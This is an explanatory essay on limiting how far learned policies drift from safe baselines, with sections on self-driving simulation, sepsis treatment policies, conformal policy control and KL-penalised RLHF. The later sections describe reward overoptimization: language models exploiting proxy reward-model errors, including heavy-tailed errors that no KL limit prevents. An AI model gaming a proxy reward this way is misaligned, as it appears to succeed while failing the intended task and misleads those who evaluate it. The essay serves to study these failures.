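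Cornelisse and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far by repeating the 2024 method with 20 billion steps of self-play, about 63 years of driving, and varying the amount of human data used for the anchor. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. The table shows the policies' results in 10,000 new scenes among replayed humans. A collision is at-fault if the policy's car caused it.

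| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But cars left the road more often, so the share of scenes completed without any failure hardly changed (96.7% without the anchor, 96.8% with it).

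The anchor also made crashes less severe. The share of collisions with a change in speed of more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. These percentages match 20 of 86 collisions and 1 of 51, but the paper counts 213 and 62 at-fault collisions, so the percentages apparently leave some out.

Much of the improvement seems to come from slowing down. Discounting encourages haste, as it did with the robot arms. The average episode took 6.4 seconds with the anchor and 3.8 seconds without it. The anchored cars also kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

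The self-play policy in this comparison had none of Gigaflow's extra reward terms, so the experiment shows that a little human data can replace a lot of reward design, but not how much that data would add to Gigaflow. A policy that drives more like people does not always crash less. On a realism score from Waymo, the large imitation model got 0.755, anchored self-play 0.725 and plain self-play 0.680, but the imitation model had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as anchored self-play.

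Researchers are still pursuing both approaches. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving and describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without any recorded trajectories. It gives each type its own way of moving, whereas Gigaflow uses the same equations of motion for pedestrians and vehicles.

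### From simulated scenes to public roads

All of these results come from simulation, and the collision rates do not carry over to real traffic. Sisask and colleagues list a collision rate of 0.43% for Gigaflow and 0.61% for the recorded human drives in the same benchmark. A collision in 0.61% of nine-second scenes would mean one every 25 minutes, and people don't crash that often. Many of the benchmark's collisions are artefacts, including about 42% of Gigaflow's 187, which came from scenes that began with two objects already overlapping. When a policy's collision rate is this low, the benchmark can't be used to tell whether it drives more safely than a person.

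Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that Gigaflow drove over 3 million km between incidents in a long simulation, while human drivers average 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. However, the same network, with its settings adjusted for safety, controlled every other road user in that simulation. Showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than the human average on public roads would take about 2.5 million km of real driving without a crash.

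Replayed humans are a limited substitute for real ones because they can't react to the car by braking for it, being confused by it, or taking advantage of its caution. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real-world driving can truly test whether a policy is compatible with people. The simulators also give the policy the positions of nearby vehicles directly, with at most simple noise. A real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors, and a collision penalty can't help it avoid a cyclist it has failed to detect.

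## Sepsis treatment and conformal control: judging a new policy from old records

Researchers can safely test a driving policy thousands of times in a simulator before putting it in a car. Doctors would not trust any existing simulator of a critically ill patient in the same way, so researchers who train a treatment policy on hospital records usually have to evaluate it on hospital records too. Those records show only what happened when doctors made the decisions.

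Sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, is a common test case. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors differ widely in how much of each they give and when.

### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a teaching hospital in Boston. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 choices. The reward was 100 if the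 patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The team counted how often each action led from each state to every other state, and used these frequencies to compute the policy with the highest expected reward. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. This threshold acts as a support limit, restricting the policy to treatments that doctors had used fairly often in that state.

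They tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

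A value of 84.5 is hard to believe as a forecast. Without discounting, it would mean that 7.8% of patients die. With the actual discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would mean that 1.4% die, assuming a stay of 14 steps, which is about the average in the Boston data. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, so better doses of two treatments would have to prevent at least half of all deaths.

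### Importance weighting

The estimates came from a method called importance weighting (or importance sampling), which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Suppose doctors give a drug to 20% of the patients in some state and a new policy would give it to 60%. Each treated patient then counts three times, and each untreated patient counts half. If 10% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones die, mortality is 18% under the doctors and

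0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

under the new policy. Nobody has to try the new policy to find this out, provided that the two groups were otherwise alike.

When treatment involves several decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the density ratios at every step. If the new policy always picks a single action in each state, as the AI Clinician does, one disagreement with the recorded actions makes the product zero. The table shows how many of 10,000 records would match such a policy from beginning to end if every step had the same independent chance of agreement.

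| Agreement at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,738 | 5,987 | 4,633 |
| 80% | 3,277 | 1,074 | 352 |
| 60% | 778 | 60 | 5 |

Even a seemingly cautious policy that agrees with doctors at 60% of steps can be judged on only about five records after 15 steps, because in all the others the doctor has departed from the policy at least once.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this loss on the same Boston database, using a similar model with 750 states and 25 actions. Three of the co-authors also helped make the AI Clinician, which appeared a few months later. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter record has fewer steps at which the doctors' action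 can differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the records of only 167 patients.

A death rate estimated from 25 patients is imprecise. If 21% of them die, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and unequal weights widen it further.

Komorowski's team avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the AI Clinician follows its recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. This makes little practical difference, because a patient whose doctor disagreed with it once still counts only about 1/2,400 as much as an otherwise identical patient whose doctor agreed.

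Because the weights vary so much, the plain weighted average can fall far outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Gottesman and colleagues obtained values many orders of magnitude beyond it. The AI Clinician's developers divided by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate within the range but introduces a bias.

### The policy that never treats anyone

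In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the same method made a policy of giving no one fluids or vasopressors seem better than every other policy, including the doctors'. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had received neither treatment, and doctors had given them neither because they were less ill.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a graph in the AI Clinician paper also showed giving no drugs scoring higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski's team built. Jeter's team argued that the AI Clinician could benefit from a similar bias. If it disagrees with the doctors about the hardest cases, those patients have almost no weight when it is judged, while the doctors are judged on all their patients, including those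 who die despite good care.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply from the AI Clinician's makers, agrees that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, but denies that the AI Clinician's policy has the same problem. It argues that a strong bias would make the policy mostly recommend no treatment, whereas the policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

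That reply is not convincing, because the policy learned its doses from the table of transitions, and the weighting was used to grade it afterwards. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still receive an inflated grade if the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations were going to recover anyway. The same fact weakens part of Jeter and colleagues' argument, since they describe the weighting as if it had rewarded the policy during training. The weighting could have had that effect only when Komorowski's team used it to choose one of the 500 models.

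*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a more dangerous version of the no-treatment policy, one that withholds drugs only from critical patients. Doctors almost never withhold drugs from these patients, so the calculation would exclude those who died in critical condition, along with most of the negative rewards. The researchers considered such evaluation so unreliable for sepsis that they left it out of their study.

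### Causes that the record leaves out

More patients would reduce the random error, but not the error that arises when doctors act on something the record does not contain. Suppose half the patients in some state look worse to an experienced doctor than their recorded measurements suggest. A drug cuts mortality from 40% to 30% in this half and from 10% to 5% in the other. Doctors give it to 90% of the patients who look worse and 10% of the rest. Mortality is then 27.5% among treated patients and 13% among untreated ones. The drug lowers mortality in both groups, but in the records it appears to roughly double the risk of death.

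The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which was rarely tried, might be better.

They also found that the AI Clinician's other piece of evidence, low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy, can be an artefact. When they plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses, the learned policy produced a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero, but so, roughly, did a random policy and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most policies recommend doses that are small compared with the largest ones doctors give. Patients whose doses were far from the recommendation had therefore mostly received very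 high doses, and these patients were the most likely to die under any policy.

The learned policy also depends on how the data are divided into states. When Gottesman's team reran their clustering with 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Choosing at random among the 25 treatments would give 4% agreement.

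Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps and to rewarding only survival. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step after a dose of vasopressor, leaving a record of a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. In their re-creation of the AI Clinician, the policy recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients with one-hour steps, and that a single unusual patient proves little. They accepted that four-hour steps are coarse but defended the reward, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes worsened survival in trials. Survival is much closer to the intended reward than blood pressure, which is a proxy.

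The support limit also let the policy recommend treatments that clinicians had rarely given. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, at most one patient in 20 had received it, so a policy that always recommends it has a density ratio of at least 20 at a single step.

### When to start vasopressin

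A more recent policy decides only when to add a second drug for septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add another, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained the policy with reinforcement learning in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a study known as OVISS that covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025), the study used 3,608 of these patients for training and the rest for validation.

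Lesnick, who reviewed the study for the medical digest JournalFeed, gives the main differences from what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30% of patients would otherwise die, this odds ratio corresponds to a mortality of about 26%.

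Far more patient records match a policy that makes a single yes-or-no decision than one that chooses among 25 doses at each of many steps. Even so, the policy would give vasopressin to at least 56% of patients who, in the records, never received it, so the records don't show how those patients would have fared under its advice.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to read such studies. They praise its validation on several independent data sets, but consider the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no benefit. The 26% in the example would be a relative risk of 0.86. Better timing or unrecorded causes might explain the difference. The model used 14 variables and had no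 information on, for example, whether the patient had received suitable antibiotics. Murray's team note that an unmeasured factor could account for the whole benefit if it was associated with both vasopressin and survival by 46% each.

The reward is another weakness. A death cost 20 points and each reduction in the norepinephrine dose earned 1, so 20 reductions could offset a death. Vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so the policy could earn reward by recommending it even if it saved nobody. Kalimouttou's team also tried weighting every part of the reward equally, but as Murray and colleagues observe, this makes deaths count for even less. The simple rules the team used for comparison were also weak, since they started vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest.

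### No prospective trial in the published evaluations

Neither policy's published evaluation includes a prospective trial, in which the policy would guide the care of new patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had tested the AI Clinician only on past records and that it was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. Murray and colleagues noted in March 2026 that OVISS had no reported prospective use either, although HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* mentions plans for it. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said that the OVISS study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

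Experiments with doctors have used hypothetical cases. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* presented the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often physicians with AI advice chose the treatment experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always following the advice. The difference matters for any future trial because doctors would follow some of the advice, and nobody has records of that combined policy.

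A randomised trial can test part of what OVISS found without using its model. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes one called VASSPR, which assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial could show whether earlier vasopressin helps on average, but not whether the learned policy chooses the right patients. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* still describes the best timing as uncertain.

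Gottesman and colleagues recommend learning policies that are close to what doctors already do, and policies that give some probability to several treatments, because more of the records then remain useful. They don't specify how close to doctors' practice a policy should be.

### A cap chosen from the data

Conformal policy control, developed by Prinster and colleagues, starts with a policy that the designers know to be safe enough and a second policy optimised for reward. The designers set a risk tolerance α, such as violating some constraint in at most 5% of cases, and the method uses data from the safe policy to decide how far it can go towards the optimised one. Both this method and a quantilizer cap the density ratio, but a quantilizer's designers have to pick the cap themselves.

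Let π₀ be the safe policy and π the optimised one. For a cap β, the constrained policy gives each action the probability

min(π(a), β × π₀(a)) / ψ,

where ψ is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives back the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Dividing by ψ means that the true limit on the density ratio is β/ψ, which can be well above β.

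In this example, a decision has three possible actions. The usual one violates the constraint 1% of the time, an alternative 2% and a bold one 30%. The safe policy chooses them 70%, 29% and 1% of the time, and the optimised policy 10%, 30% and 60%. The last two columns show what the method would estimate from 1,000 or 100 records of the safe policy if violations occurred in the records exactly as often as expected.

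| Cap β | Probability of the bold action | True risk | Estimate, 1,000 records | Estimate, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 (safe policy) | 1% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 7.4% | 9.2% | 23% |
| 60 (optimised policy) | 60% | 18.7% | 23% | 49% |

The estimates use importance weighting with one deliberately pessimistic addition. If w is the weight of each record and ℓ its loss (here 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), the estimate is

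(Σ wℓ + w_max × B) / (Σ w + w_max),

where B is the worst possible loss and w_max the largest weight that any new action could have. In effect, the method adds an imaginary record in which the action with the largest weight went as badly as possible. With β = 2 and 100 records, w_max is 4.8, and this one record raises the estimate from 3.1% to 7.5%.

The algorithm starts at the smallest β on a grid, calculates the estimate, and moves up until the estimate exceeds α. It then returns the last value that passed. With a tolerance of 5%, it would choose a cap of 2 with 1,000 records and a cap of 1 with 100. The records still provide less evidence as the policy moves further from the safe one, but the algorithm now keeps the policy closer to the safe one when evidence is limited.

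To act, the system uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability

min(1, β × π₀(a)/π(a)),

or else draws again. At β = 2, it always accepts the usual action and the alternative, but accepts the bold one only one time in 30. It needs 2.4 draws on average. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and reject in a similar way. Neither policy needs retraining, so designers can change the tolerance at any time and pay only in computation.

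### Why picking the boldest safe-looking policy is biased

If designers estimate the risk of many candidate policies and deploy the boldest one whose estimate is below the tolerance, they may choose an unsafe policy whose estimate is low by chance. Suppose 20 policies all have a true risk of 6%, the tolerance is 5%, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each estimate has a 16% chance of falling below the tolerance. The chance that at least one does is 97%, and the designers would then deploy a policy with a true risk of 6%.

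The AI Clinician's developers faced this problem when they chose, from 500 models, the one with the highest lower confidence bound. They report that this bound consistently exceeded the doctors' upper bound provided they built enough models, which we would also expect if luck contributed. Testing the chosen model on records from new hospitals removed the bias from picking the best of 500, but not the biases that the old and new records share.

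Conformal policy control accounts for the choice of cap in its calculation. The search starts at the safest cap, moves upwards and stops at the first failure, so it cannot skip a cap that looks dangerous to reach a looser one that looks safe. A few lucky records could still let the search go one step too far, and the guarantee includes a term for this.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

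α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures how sensitive the chosen cap is to the data: it is the average relative change in β when one record is exchanged for another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and the cap typically changes by 2%, the guaranteed limit is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%.

With many records, a single one should matter little, and the limit approaches the declared 5%.

The result holds for a finite number of records and needs no model of the loss or the reward. It does require that

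- the safe policy's true risk is at most α,
- the loss has a known upper limit,
- both policies give some probability to the same actions, which designers can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimised one,
- the system can calculate the probability of each action under both policies, and
- the situations that arise, and the way the world responds to actions, stay the same.

The proof also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, a system's data come from several policies, and computing exact weights would require summing over all the orders in which the data could have arisen. That takes too long, so the practical version treats the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates w_max from samples. The proof does not cover these approximations.

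The fourth condition is the main obstacle to using the method on records like the AI Clinician's. Nobody knows how likely a particular doctor was to give a particular dose, and a model of the doctors would only estimate it. If the safe policy is a computer program, the probabilities are known exactly. The program also acts only on the information it receives, so a doctor's unrecorded impressions can't distort the comparison. To get the same benefit in a hospital, researchers would need data from treatments assigned with known probabilities, for instance by randomising doses within the accepted range.

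### Tests on medical answers, active learning and molecules

Prinster's team began with a related method that calibrates a threshold instead of a policy. They used answers to medical questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model. A second model had split the answers into separate claims. The system gives each claim a confidence score and deletes claims that score below the threshold. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

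Standard conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, but that assumption fails here. For example, an answer might contain a false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and true claims with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the share of false claims from one third to one half, and raising it to 0.85 leaves only the false claim. The new method starts at the strictest threshold, searches downwards and stops at the first failure. The share of false claims, averaged over 25 random splits, stayed at or below every target, and the method retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, often far more. The guarantee for thresholds depends on how smoothly the loss changes with the threshold, which designers cannot control. When β limits a policy, the definition of the constrained policy provides the smoothness.

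The second experiment was in active learning, where a system chooses which examples to learn from next. It used data on robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. The system preferred the examples it was most uncertain about, and the researchers defined the forbidden examples so that this preference would lead straight to them. With a tolerance of 20%, conformal policy control kept violations at the target while the system's prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unrestricted system.

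In the third test, a small language model had to improve sequences of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial function that imitates the design of biological molecules. Some sequences are infeasible, just as some proteins may be impossible to produce. The safe policy had learned from the history of a simpler search, and each later round trained the model further on its own results. More than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible when there was no limit. Adding a limit kept that rate under control while still allowing the sequences to improve. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

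A tolerance of 60% is reasonable when a failure wastes one evaluation. None of the experiments involved real molecules or patients, so they show that the calculation works as intended but give little evidence of how much improvement would remain at the tolerances medicine requires.

### What an average leaves open

The guarantee applies to the average loss over all cases and all the calibration data the designers might have collected. A policy with an overall risk of 5% could therefore have a risk of 1% for nine in ten patients and 41% for the remaining tenth. Prinster and colleagues say that stronger guarantees for individual situations would need further assumptions or a more cautious policy.

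Certifying that a disaster is very rare takes a great many records. If the worst loss is 1, the imaginary record keeps the risk estimate at about w_max/n for n records, even when the calibration data contain no violations. To certify a risk of one in a million for a policy whose largest weight is 10, the designers would need about 10 million records from the safe policy.

The method controls only the loss it is given. For example, a medical system whose loss counts false statements may still frighten patients with true ones. The cap on the density ratio, β, also limits unmeasured harms, but the algorithm chooses it using only the measured loss. If bold actions seldom cause that loss, the algorithm may set the cap so high that it hardly restricts any actions, including those whose harm nobody recorded.

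If the environment changes, for example because a hospital admits sicker patients or bacteria become resistant to the usual antibiotics, the old records may no longer describe the consequences of any action. The safe policy itself may then exceed the tolerance. In that case, a cap that keeps the new policy close to the safe one does not help until the designers collect new data and recalibrate.

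## Language models: how much reward a limit on divergence allows

A language model computes the probability of every word it writes, whereas researchers can only estimate how likely a doctor was to give a particular dose. Developers can therefore measure how far training has moved a model from its initial imitation of people. They usually limit that distance with a KL penalty.

### From imitation to reward

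*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text and then to imitate written demonstrations of good answers. Both stages are behavioural cloning, and together they produce the base policy.

Good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model uses the same formula as D-REX, in which only differences between scores matter. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the base policy. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also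 restricts the size of each update.

### The policy that a KL penalty favours

Treat a whole response y as one action. Let π₀ be the base policy, r(y) the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀).

The best policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under the base policy and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

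r(y) = λ ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z.

If we put this into the objective, the base probabilities cancel and leave

λ ln Z − λ × KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose the base policy gives a plain response (reward 0) half the time, a good one (reward 1) 49% of the time and a rare one (reward 3) 1% of the time.

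| λ | Plain | Good | Rare | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 66% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 44% | 49% | 1.93 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 98% | 2.97 | 4.46 |

A weak penalty gives an excellent model if the rare response deserves its 3 points, but if the reward model overrates that response, training increases the frequency of a mistake 98-fold.

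### The square-root law

Since no policy can push the penalised objective above λ ln Z, a KL budget also limits the reward. If the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then λ ln Z is the base average plus σ²/(2λ). A policy with a KL divergence of K can therefore gain at most

λK + σ²/(2λ)

over the base average. This holds for every λ, and the tightest version, at λ = σ/√(2K), is

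gain ≤ σ√(2K).

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind. The optimal policy reaches the limit exactly by shifting the bell curve of rewards upwards without changing its width. A divergence of 1 nat allows an average gain of 1.41 standard deviations, which makes the average response as good as the base policy's 92nd percentile, and doubling that gain takes 4 nats.

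Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the optimal policy's gain for any distribution of rewards:

λ × (KL(π\*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π\*)).

For normally distributed rewards, both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), and the formula gives σ²/λ, which equals σ√(2K), the square-root law. The result therefore extends that law to rewards that are not normally distributed, although the paper presents it as a disproof. For example, if an answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, and the base policy is right 10% of the time, a policy that is always right gains 0.9 with a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Allowing more divergence cannot increase the gain.

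Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the best possible gain before any training, using only samples from the base policy. The estimate works well when the limit on divergence is small. With normally distributed rewards, estimating Z to within about 10% takes roughly 5,000 samples at 2 nats but over 2 million at 5 nats, because rare high-scoring responses make up more of the average that defines Z.

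### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, needs no training and caps the density ratio at n. If u is the share of base responses that the chosen one beats, the density ratio is nu^(n−1). The average of ln u under this policy is −1/n, which gives a KL divergence of

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this is exact if no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise. The table compares best-of-n with the square-root limit for normally distributed rewards, measured in standard deviations.

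| n | KL in nats | Largest possible gain at that KL | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the reward that its KL divergence allows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found much the same with real language models. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on a safety task and a summarisation task, while PPO and a newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), were well below it.

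At n = 16, the KL-optimal policy gets about 8% more reward than best-of-16, but it doesn't cap the density ratio. Suppose the base policy produces a harmful response once in a billion times, and the reward model scores it 10 standard deviations above average. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a billion. The KL-optimal policy with the same penalty strength returns it about 3% of the time.

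### When the intended reward falls

These gains are all in the proxy reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to the intended reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

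The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, it would peak at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, and return to the base level at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

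One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With the smallest samples, the answers made little sense. Out of 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up does not capture errors that come from differences between the gold model and human judgement.

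The fall in gold reward must come from the proxy becoming less accurate on the unusual responses that optimisation favours. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of gold reward on average, however far optimisation goes.

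Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed the fall in gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and training on the same data four times did not help. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as ending training early, which also stops the policy from moving further. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

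Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods rearrange the formula for the optimal policy so that a response's log density ratio serves as its reward, then train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimization.

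### A second limit, from the amount of feedback

Aouad and colleagues ask how large a KL budget a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give the policy no information about the rest. The best response in a set improves only slowly as the set grows. If p is one in a thousand, the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 4.2 with 3 million. Increasing the KL budget beyond about 6.4 nats in the first case, or 8.7 in the second, does not raise this limit. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with enough well-chosen comparisons, a policy can achieve a gain of the same order as the limit.

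To test the formula, the team repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The experiment therefore confirms that returns diminish steeply, but it does little to identify the exact form of the curve. The theory does not predict the fall that Gao's team observed, and it does not account for a reward model's ability to generalize to responses similar to those it has seen.

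### Heavy-tailed errors and chi-squared penalties

Kwa and colleagues proved that no KL limit, however small, prevents a policy from exploiting reward errors if those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The policy can then exploit ever larger errors less often, while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that, for every t above 1, the reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces responses overrated by more than t points with probability 10/t raises the average overrating by about 15 points, whatever t is.

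| t | How often the base policy is overrated by more than t | New policy | KL in nats | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | one in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 100 million |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the base policy 99.999% of the time, so users would notice hardly any improvement despite the huge proxy reward. With exponential tails, where the base probability is e^(−t), the same approach would require a divergence of close to 10 nats, however large t became.

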